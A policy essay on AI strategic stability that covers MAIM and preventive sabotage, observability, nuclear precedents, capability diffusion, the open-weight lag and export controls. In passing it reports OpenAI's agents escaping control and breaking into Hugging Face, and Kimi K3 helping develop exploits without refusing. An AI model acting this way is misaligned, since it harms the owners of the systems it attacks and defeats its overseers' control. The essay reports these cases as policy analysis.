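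This is a strong argument about what AI could do, but leaders act on what they believe it could do, as Mueller points out in the same collection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how foreign governments might fear that the United States would use powerful AI to end their countries' independence, which the paper calls "trampling". According to the paper, this fear may tempt them into preventive conflict even if nobody knows whether such dominance is possible.

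The claim about loss of control adds something that ordinary preventive war lacks. A state can usually take comfort if its rival's new weapon fails, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might harm every country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In its model, a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

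Here I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a strike that is 90% likely to work is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 122, but one that is 10% likely to work requires a prize of at least 9,100. A state with a secure ability to retaliate can therefore wait safely. In the model, the runner-up in an AI race has no such safety, because it is dominated if the leader keeps control of its AI and ruined along with the leader if the leader loses control. But the model assumes that the winner will dominate completely, which Fearon disputes.

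Fear of losing control may also restrain the leader, since it would suffer the same disaster as its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve states' own interests once they think losing control would be harmful enough. A rival worried about loss of control can appeal to that shared interest, while one worried about domination has little to offer the leader except threats. The Hugging Face incident gave governments some evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, though the harm was far smaller than the argument for a moratorium requires.

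### Seeing it in time

The second premise is probably the weakest. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), listed four difficulties. Governments can count chips and data centres, but these are unreliable guides to progress. Progress may come faster than intelligence agencies can follow it. Development is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying on a project can itself provoke a crisis, partly because it looks much like stealing the technology. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which it credited partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

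Poor visibility produces false alarms as well as missed threats. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Its opponent's intelligence services would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance of a true alarm is then 4.5% and of a false one 9.5%, so about two-thirds of alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but false alarms will usually outnumber true ones when the feared event is rare and the evidence is ambiguous.

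*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, uses a formal model to argue that the threat of preventive war deters a rival from arming and keeps the peace if the threatening state can see clearly whether the rival is arming. If it cannot, the rival is tempted to arm in secret, and the state may attack on suspicion alone. In the model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

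Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. The first point is fair, since MAIM did not create the incentive to attack. But poor visibility still weakens the prediction that rivals will act in time, and the proposed inspections do not yet exist on the necessary scale.

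Even with perfect visibility into a rival's AI research, a state would still have to decide what to look for. A nuclear explosion is a clear event, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the concern that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

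Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that deterrence often works without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because destroying a power grid is plainly hostile, whereas AI companies train slightly better models every few months. A rival that waits for an unmistakable provocation may act too late.

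### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a state gains little by giving in to MAIM. If it stops, it loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. The objection is easier to judge in symbols. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from finishing the project, and K the loss from sabotage beyond the programme itself. If stopping counts as zero, racing pays when

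(1 − q)G > qK

Suppose a state gains G if its AI programme succeeds and loses K if a rival sabotages it. If sabotage damages only the programme, K is close to zero, and racing is worthwhile even if sabotage is very likely to succeed. If G is 100 and K is 50, racing stops being worthwhile once sabotage is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. To deter racing, the threat must therefore be very reliable or extend well beyond the AI programme, and the wider threat makes war more likely.

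Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, covert sabotage and assassination of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would disable electronics across the continental United States. Governments already use the mildest of these against one another, but he thinks China is much less likely to carry out the more severe ones. If the mild attacks fail, each side has to guess how far the other will go.

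Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that sabotage would still slow such a state, force it to spend heavily on protection and reveal its intentions. They also deny that MAIM depends on knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is responsible. This is true of the risk, but they also want states to use small attacks to communicate growing alarm, and a victim can't understand the message if it doesn't know who sent it or thinks the sabotage was an accident.

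*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the broader argument that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself aggression, so sabotage is self-defence. It therefore describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as "preemption", though by Mueller's definitions sabotaging a model still in training is preventive. The disagreement is partly about words, but it would matter a great deal when the victim's government decided whether to retaliate.

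In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. As in the worked example, the difficulty is that an assurance has to remain believable after power has shifted. As an unusual remedy, Delaney considers building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create successors without the same restriction. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself. A foreign government would also need some way to check that the restriction existed and could not be removed.

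### One site or many

The chance that sabotage succeeds depends heavily on how many sites the attacker must destroy. If each strike has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of destroying all n sites is 0.8ⁿ. If success would avert a loss of 100 and the whole operation brings a loss of 30, the attack's expected value is 100 × 0.8ⁿ − 30.

| Sites | Chance of destroying all | Value of the attack | Chance of at least one theft, at 5% per site |
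|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50 | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 3 | 23% |
| 6 | 26% | −4 | 26% |
| 10 | 11% | −19 | 40% |

Once there is a sixth site, the attack is no longer worthwhile. With G at 100 and K at 50, an 80% chance of sabotage was also enough to deter the racing state, but a 33% chance is not. Dispersal makes a capability harder to destroy but, as the last column shows, easier to copy.

Spreading a project across several sites protects it only if one surviving site is enough. This is roughly true of model weights, because a single copy preserves the model. It is much less true of a training run that needs most of a country's advanced chips at once. If a project has ten sites and needs six to continue, the attacker has to destroy only five. With one strike on each site and an 80% chance of success per strike, the chance of destroying at least five is more than 99%. Shared power lines or a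 common chip supplier would weaken the protection further, since one strike could stop several sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently exposed in this way. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. Delaney replies that a determined state could build hardened sites underground or spread training over many locations, though it would lose time and money. Both may be right, in which case MAIM would be most credible now and less so as states adapt.

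*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours resilience over winning or slowing the race. A state that can ride out an attack, or a rival's temporary lead, has less to fear and is a less tempting target. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while projects remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might advise against the strongest level of computer security, because it would stop rivals from seeing a project's progress and push them from cyberattacks towards missiles.

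A state that can steal a rival's model has less reason to destroy it. Mueller suggests that China might follow closely behind the United States by relying on espionage and its own skill at applying technology, in which case a preventive attack would damage the source it was copying. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leading models. Better protection against theft may therefore make attack more attractive to some rivals, but leaving models easy to steal would also allow criminals and every other hostile state to take them.

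### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody is known to have attacked an AI project to stop it from maturing, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely where the two states had already fought, where their foreign policies diverged, and where the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The results suggest that states fear particular owners as well as the weapon itself, as when China's bomb alarmed the United States more than Britain's did.

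Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor, a single, visible target, is the best-known case. Israeli aircraft bombed the French-built reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the longer-term effects were mixed. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no dedicated weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb, before the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

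Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor clearly strengthened Saddam's motive to build nuclear weapons and drove the work into secrecy, which made the next attack harder to plan. Whether it sped Iraq up is less certain, because nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, and he might have started a weapons programme anyway. In Syria, by contrast, no evidence has emerged that the government rebuilt the suspected reactor Israel destroyed in September 2007.

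Sabotage by software has had smaller effects. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

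Stuxnet also spread to around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. It did little damage there because its destructive part acted only on equipment configured like that at Natanz. But its makers lost control of who had it, and other attackers soon adopted one of the Windows flaws it used.

The attacks of 2025 were far larger. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, hitting nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. An early, leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The estimates differ partly because damage to buildings is a poor guide to how much material and skill survived. Just before the war, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had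 about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and in the following months inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a feared capability before it is usable. It offers less support for the hope that such attacks produce a stable balance. Years of sabotage, assassinations and threats did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first bombing campaign ended. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so each would have to be far more cautious about attacking the other.

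### Data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the renewed war, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network. Amazon builds these zones so that one can fail without the others, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once. The table's assumption of independence may therefore make a dispersed network look more resilient than it is.

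These attacks are weak evidence for MAIM. Iran's Fars news agency linked the one in Bahrain to the support such centres might be giving to enemy military and intelligence work. That work may have involved AI, but this would be a reason to attack a capability already in use rather than to stop one from maturing. The sites also provided general cloud computing to many customers. Mueller had already noted, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AI facilities could become targets in wars that began for other reasons.

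## How capabilities become cheaper to copy and controls wear out

Theft and sabotage matter most while few parties hold a capability, and many capabilities do not stay scarce for long. Once one developer has shown that something can be done, others can usually do it for less because they know it is possible, they can buy better equipment, and some of the method has often become public. A rule that once had to restrain five governments may later have to restrain five hundred companies.

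Cheap computers gave the public encryption that governments had largely reserved for themselves. In the early 1970s Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but American academics published the same idea in 1976. Few people then had a computer that could use it. By 1991 home computers could, and the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program for them.

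### Value against cost

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this process for AI. The framework, which RAND published in August, starts from a comparison. An actor has a reason to acquire a capability when its value to that actor, V, exceeds the cost of acquiring it, C. The rest follows in four steps:

1. A leading developer demonstrates a capability. C then tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
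2. As C falls, it drops below V for more and more actors.
3. The regime, meaning the laws and other controls meant to limit access, tolerates only some of these actors. The gap between those who want the capability and those allowed to have it widens.
4. Someone has to police that gap. If the burden outgrows what the regime can sustain, the regime fails.

Controls can therefore weaken while policy stays the same. Raising the cost, C, deters only actors for whom the capability is barely worth its current cost. Suppose a capability costs $10 million and a new rule doubles that. The rule stops a company that values the capability at $12 million. It makes no difference to a government that would pay $1 billion, or to a hobbyist who could not afford the original price.

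Sytsma argues that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. RAND did not list the three in its published summary, so the following is a reconstruction from the parts of the model and may differ from Sytsma's own list:

- Falling costs push the number of actors who want the capability above the number the regime tolerates.
- The burden of enforcement rises with the number of extra actors.
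- The regime's capacity does not keep up with that burden.

On this reading, governments have the most influence over the second and third conditions. They can choose cheaper ways to enforce a rule and can spend more on enforcement. They can also raise the cost of a capability for a time, but no single government can stop researchers around the world from improving chips and algorithms.

The model's weakest assumption may be that demand grows as costs fall, because the capability can also become less valuable. Nuclear weapons technology became easier to obtain in the later twentieth century, yet Argentina and Brazil gave up programmes that could have led to a bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. A government would struggle to make AI less valuable to companies, because almost any company might want a better AI model for legitimate reasons, while few have any use for a nuclear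 weapon.

### How much time a control buys

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from RAND. Five actors want a capability at first. Its cost falls threefold each year, and the number of actors who want it triples each year. The regime tolerates ten holders and can police thirty more, so it fails when the number passes forty:

5 × 3ᵗ = 40, so t = ln 8 / ln 3 ≈ 1.9 years

For the first seven and a half months, fewer than ten actors want the capability, so the control regime has nobody to police. The regime then goes from no excess demand to collapse in about fifteen months.

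Doubling the cost of acquiring the capability halves the number of interested actors at any given date and postpones the failure by ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The table compares this with two ways of improving enforcement.

| Change to the example | Regime fails after | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | – |
| Acquisition cost doubles | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |
| Regime can police 60 extra actors instead of 30 | 2.4 years | 6.1 months |
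| Regime can police 30 at first, and twice as many each year | 4.5 years | 31 months |

The last row shows why Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. An inspector can visit only so many holders in person. If automated monitoring were to halve every year the cost of watching each actor, the same budget would cover twice as many actors each year. In this example, the regime would last more than twice as long but would still fail, because demand triples while capacity only doubles.

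The time gained by raising the cost depends only on how fast that cost is falling. If the cost falls k-fold each year, multiplying it by m buys

ln m / ln k years

If the cost of a capability falls threefold each year, doubling that cost sets everyone back 7.6 months, regardless of how many actors there are or how much they want the capability. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the delay would be only 3.6 months. A permanent control, such as an export rule that makes chips more expensive for a rival, therefore produces a single delay, and a government that wants another has to raise the cost again.

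The smooth curve omits sudden drops in cost. If a model is stolen or its weights are released openly, the cost of its capabilities can fall overnight to little more than the cost of running it. Making training more expensive doesn't slow the spread of a model that people can already download.

### Estimates of the falling cost

Training an AI model to a given standard becomes cheaper mainly because chips perform more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil et al., 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The estimate draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023.

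The computing requirement falls more than fivefold a year if the halving time is five months, but less than twofold if it is fourteen. This difference matters for policy because a control that doubles an actor's costs delays the actor by one halving time, which might be five months or fourteen. Cheaper hardware shortens both figures. If computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which is about what Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found for graphics chips in 2022, the range becomes roughly four to ten months.

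The average gain from better algorithms can also hide differences between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and searched the literature for the rest. Together, these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier work implied 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation used. A poorly funded group training a small model has therefore gained much less from better algorithms than a large company has.

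Well-funded followers, however, have recently caught up faster than these estimates predict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 with an estimated one-eleventh of GPT-5's training computation. If efficiency tripled each year, the computation needed would have fallen by only about 40% in that time.

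The comparison is rough because Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5's computation speculative and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. But a gap this large suggests that followers save money in other ways too. They can learn from published methods, improve a model after its main training run, or use distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to make distillation unattractive.

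### The open-weight lag

Most people who want an advanced capability will wait for someone to release a good enough model rather than train their own. The delay between a leading closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability therefore roughly measures how long a developer can keep a capability from an opportunistic adversary by restricting access to its own product.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months, or eight points on the index, since January. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months and about seven points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

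The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber ability separately and found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was narrowing. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind comparable closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

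The lower end of AISI's range comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the leaders when it was new. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

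Epoch's and AISI's results may be compatible, because they measured different abilities over different periods. Each result also depends on a handful of releases, so one strong model can shift it by a month or more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, put the lag at four to eight months for models in general. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

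Small differences between these figures may be misleading. Developers can train their models towards well-known public tests, which may make an open-weight model look closer to the leading models than it is in practice. Testers may also underrate an open-weight model if they rent it from a company that runs it badly. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

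A more basic problem is that the usual calculation is backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open-weight model's date with that of the first closed model with the same score. By this method GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it took that long to match GPT-5.4's score of 51 on a general index. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't indicate how long open-weight developers would need to match that.

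Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart offers some evidence that the hardest skills take longer to spread. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped develop exploits without refusing.

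Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, using it can be very cheap. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest at that kind of attack. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and a closed model both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed model cost $12.50. An attacker who needs only those simpler skills can get the same results for about a forty-fifth of the price.

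### Efficiency also helps the leader

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a less pessimistic account of falling costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguished an access effect, which increases the number of actors who can train a model to a given standard, from a performance effect, which raises the standard each actor can reach on the same budget. Because of the performance effect, the actor with the largest budget can reach new capabilities first.

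Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on training a model and a follower can spend $50 million. As before, efficiency triples each year.

| Year | Cost of matching the leader's first model | What the leader's $1 billion buys, at year 0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |

The follower can afford to train the leader's original model after about 2.7 years. By then the leader can train one with twenty times as much effective computation, so it is as far ahead as it was at the start, even though the original capability has spread.

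If a dangerous ability appears first at one of a few large developers, defenders may get a warning. The developer can test for the ability, tell governments and software makers what it has found, and help them prepare before smaller groups catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore urged the biggest spenders on computation to evaluate their models and share information about them, and governments to prepare for the same abilities to become widely available. AISI likewise describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

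This argument is sound within limits, and it is compatible with Sytsma's model, since capabilities eventually spread in both. But a warning depends on the developer looking for the right ability, recognising it and being willing to share what it learns. OpenAI missed several signs of its agents' behaviour in the weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and a hostile state with the largest budget would not be willing to share.

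Defenders then have to act within the lag of four to seven months. WannaCry spread through unpatched computers two months after Microsoft had issued a fix. The lag is longer than that, but a hospital that rarely updates its computers could still be open to attack with last year's model. The leader's newer model protects the hospital only if someone uses it to find the weaknesses and someone else fixes them.

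### Controls that move users elsewhere

Raising the cost of a controlled product can make matters worse when an adequate substitute exists. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels a society can monitor, such as hosted models, and channels it cannot, such as weights running on private machines. Depending on the relative costs, a measure can steer users into the monitored channel, change little, or speed up uncontrolled spread.

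For example, suppose a job costs a company $10 with a hosted model and $12 with a downloaded model of equal quality. If an identity check raises the hosted price to $11, the company keeps using the hosted model. If stricter checks raise it to $15, the company switches to the downloaded model, which nobody can monitor. The company would stay with the hosted model if the government could also raise the cost of the downloaded one to $16, but this is difficult when the files are already on thousands of computers.

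In July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators also switched from hosted models to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because of the hosted models' safety filters. A company that switches once may build its systems around the open-weight model and keep using it.

Some users can also evade a control and keep using the restricted product. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models in China. Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to pursue them. Even so, each reseller adds to the work of enforcement, and shutting one down may do little if another can open an account the next day.

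### Downstream chokepoints

Sytsma concludes that measures such as export controls and cloud access rules delay the spread of AI capabilities for a limited time and may never contain it permanently. Governments should use that time to build safeguards and defences at the later steps that turn an AI capability into a particular harm. The inputs to those steps may remain scarce, and therefore controllable, after the models have spread.

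The case for this is that models are easier to copy than physical goods. A copied model can explain how to use a machine or a chemical, but the person who copied it still has to obtain the machine or chemical. Physical goods may also be easier to police. In the earlier illustration, 405 actors would want the capability after four years. If all of them needed a product that only eight companies made, a government could supervise those companies instead of the 405 actors. How strong the argument is therefore depends on whether an attack requires such a product.

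An attack that needs only software often has no step at which a third party can easily stop it. Someone who wants to break into a company's network with a downloaded model needs a computer or rented server and a way in, such as a software flaw or stolen password. Servers are easy to rent, and criminals already trade passwords and access to networks. Extortionists also need a way to collect payment, which gives banks and cryptocurrency exchanges a chance to stop them, but attackers who only want to destroy data, as NotPetya's operators did, don't need to be paid.

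Defenders can still make the attack harder by repairing flaws, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and began after the attacker had gained access to the network, so success in them is weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a well-protected company. But unlike controlling a scarce input, repairing millions of computers requires every owner to act. For software, Sytsma's advice to invest in defences is much sounder than hoping to find a chokepoint.

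The claim is stronger for an attack that needs physical materials. To make a biological weapon, a person needs laboratory equipment, a pathogen or the means to construct one, and enough skill to grow and spread it. Suppliers can check their customers, and companies that make custom DNA can screen their orders. In a separate study of AI and biological weapons, RAND (2026) found that denying key materials and information may stop someone working alone with few resources.

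A well-funded group or a state is much harder to stop in this way because it may have its own laboratories, suppliers and pathogen collections. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the study concluded that such actors might be immune to access controls, and that governments would have to deter them by convincing them that an attack would bring serious consequences and be unlikely to succeed. Screening the products and customers involved in making biological weapons is only one of the study's nine recommended measures. The others include limiting access to sensitive AI systems, monitoring how people use models, and responding faster to outbreaks.

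Monitoring a chokepoint can be useful even when it fails to stop an attacker. An attacker might question several AI models, order DNA from different companies and buy equipment from others, so that no single company sees anything alarming. RAND argues that the pattern could be a clear warning if companies and governments combined their records. This requires shared systems that no company, agency or country can build alone and that may take years to create. Controls on AI models would have to provide a long enough delay to build them.

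Physical chokepoints can also become less effective. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and infected nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had money and equipment, and expert advice from an AI model might have helped it catch the mistake. Sytsma's argument therefore applies best to inputs that stay scarce however good the advice becomes, such as enriched uranium. It applies less well to pathogens, which can be grown from a small sample.

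## Export controls and other dual-use law

Export controls are well suited to enriched uranium, which a buyer has to get from one of a few suppliers and move across a border, but poorly suited to software, which can be copied across a border in seconds. Governments have applied the same body of law to both. Since 2022 the United States has also applied it to the chips that train AI models and, on paper, to some of the models themselves.

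### How the controls work

Export controls start with a control list, which describes goods, software and technical information precisely enough for exporters to tell whether their products are on it. Exporters usually need a licence to send a listed item abroad. Before granting one, officials ask who will use the item, what for, and whether the buyer might pass it on. They can also demand a signed statement from the end user, or check later that the item is still where it should be.

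No list can cover every item that could be misused, so many governments add a catch-all clause. The clause requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the item will go to a weapons programme or be put to another forbidden use.

Export controls generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain and share. Requiring a licence for it would achieve little, since adversaries can read it too, and in the United States would also raise free-speech objections. Oddly, this exemption means that a company may need a licence to email a design to one foreign engineer but not to publish it openly.

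Three groups of governments agree on common lists, so that a buyer whom one country turns away cannot simply go to the next.

| Group | Origin | What its lists cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Formed after India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear material, reactors and enrichment equipment; dual-use goods such as special steels |
| Australia Group | Formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran | Chemicals, pathogens and production equipment, such as certain fermenters of 20 litres or more |
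| Wassenaar Arrangement | Founded in 1996, after the end of the West's Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc | Conventional arms; dual-use electronics, computers and software |

None of these groups is based on a treaty. Members decide by consensus, write the lists into their own laws and issue their own licences. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block additions to that group's lists. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

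### Why nuclear controls work fairly well

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. Natural uranium is only about 0.71% uranium-235. The amount of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of enriched product is

(product share − waste share) / (natural share − waste share)

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 219 kilograms of natural uranium. One bomb takes about six tonnes, as well as an enrichment plant whose parts few companies can make. Inspectors can weigh the uranium, and governments can watch the companies. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya did not get those parts, and replacements could not be sent electronically.

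Buyers still found gaps in the controls. Pakistan ordered components that the lists did not yet cover, and before the 1991 Gulf War Iraq bought dual-use machine tools and electronics from Western suppliers for its bomb programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded in 1992 with a separate list of dual-use goods. The controls did not stop Pakistan, but they probably slowed it, because it had to assemble its plant piece by piece, often covertly.

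### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally sell only weak versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Finding one of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use domestically would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

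PGP, the free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, was soon circulating abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1997 his company used the publication exemption to export the source code of a new version legally, as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

Foreign buyers also had adequate substitutes. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That year a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules violated free speech, in a suit by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before it could, the government let companies export most encryption products after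 a one-time review, and let anyone export published source code after giving notice.

For several years, the policy kept encryption in many products sold abroad weak enough for American intelligence to break. It also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak export mode and that an attacker could trick a connection into using it, which exposed American users along with everyone else.

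### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a device's protections to extract data or change how programs run. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

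The control on information caused the most trouble. An engineer who finds a flaw and shows a foreign software maker how to exploit it may send much the same information as a spyware developer would. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a strict American version in May 2015, it received nearly 300 comments. Security companies feared they would need licences to discuss an attack with their own foreign staff. The same year, HP withdrew because of the legal complications as sponsor of a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws to phone makers.

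In December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on tools. The United States' own version did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

The revised control is much better targeted, but it still restrains only people who apply for licences. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, needed only a portable drive and an encrypted connection to sell exploits to a Russian broker. A government can also license a sale that others would condemn, as Israel did when it let NSO Group sell Pegasus spyware to governments that reportedly used it against journalists.

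### Chips

AI training requires chips, so export officials again had a physical input to control. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes this as a "chokepoint" strategy aimed at chips, chipmaking machines, parts for those machines, and chip design software, all areas in which the United States and its allies led.

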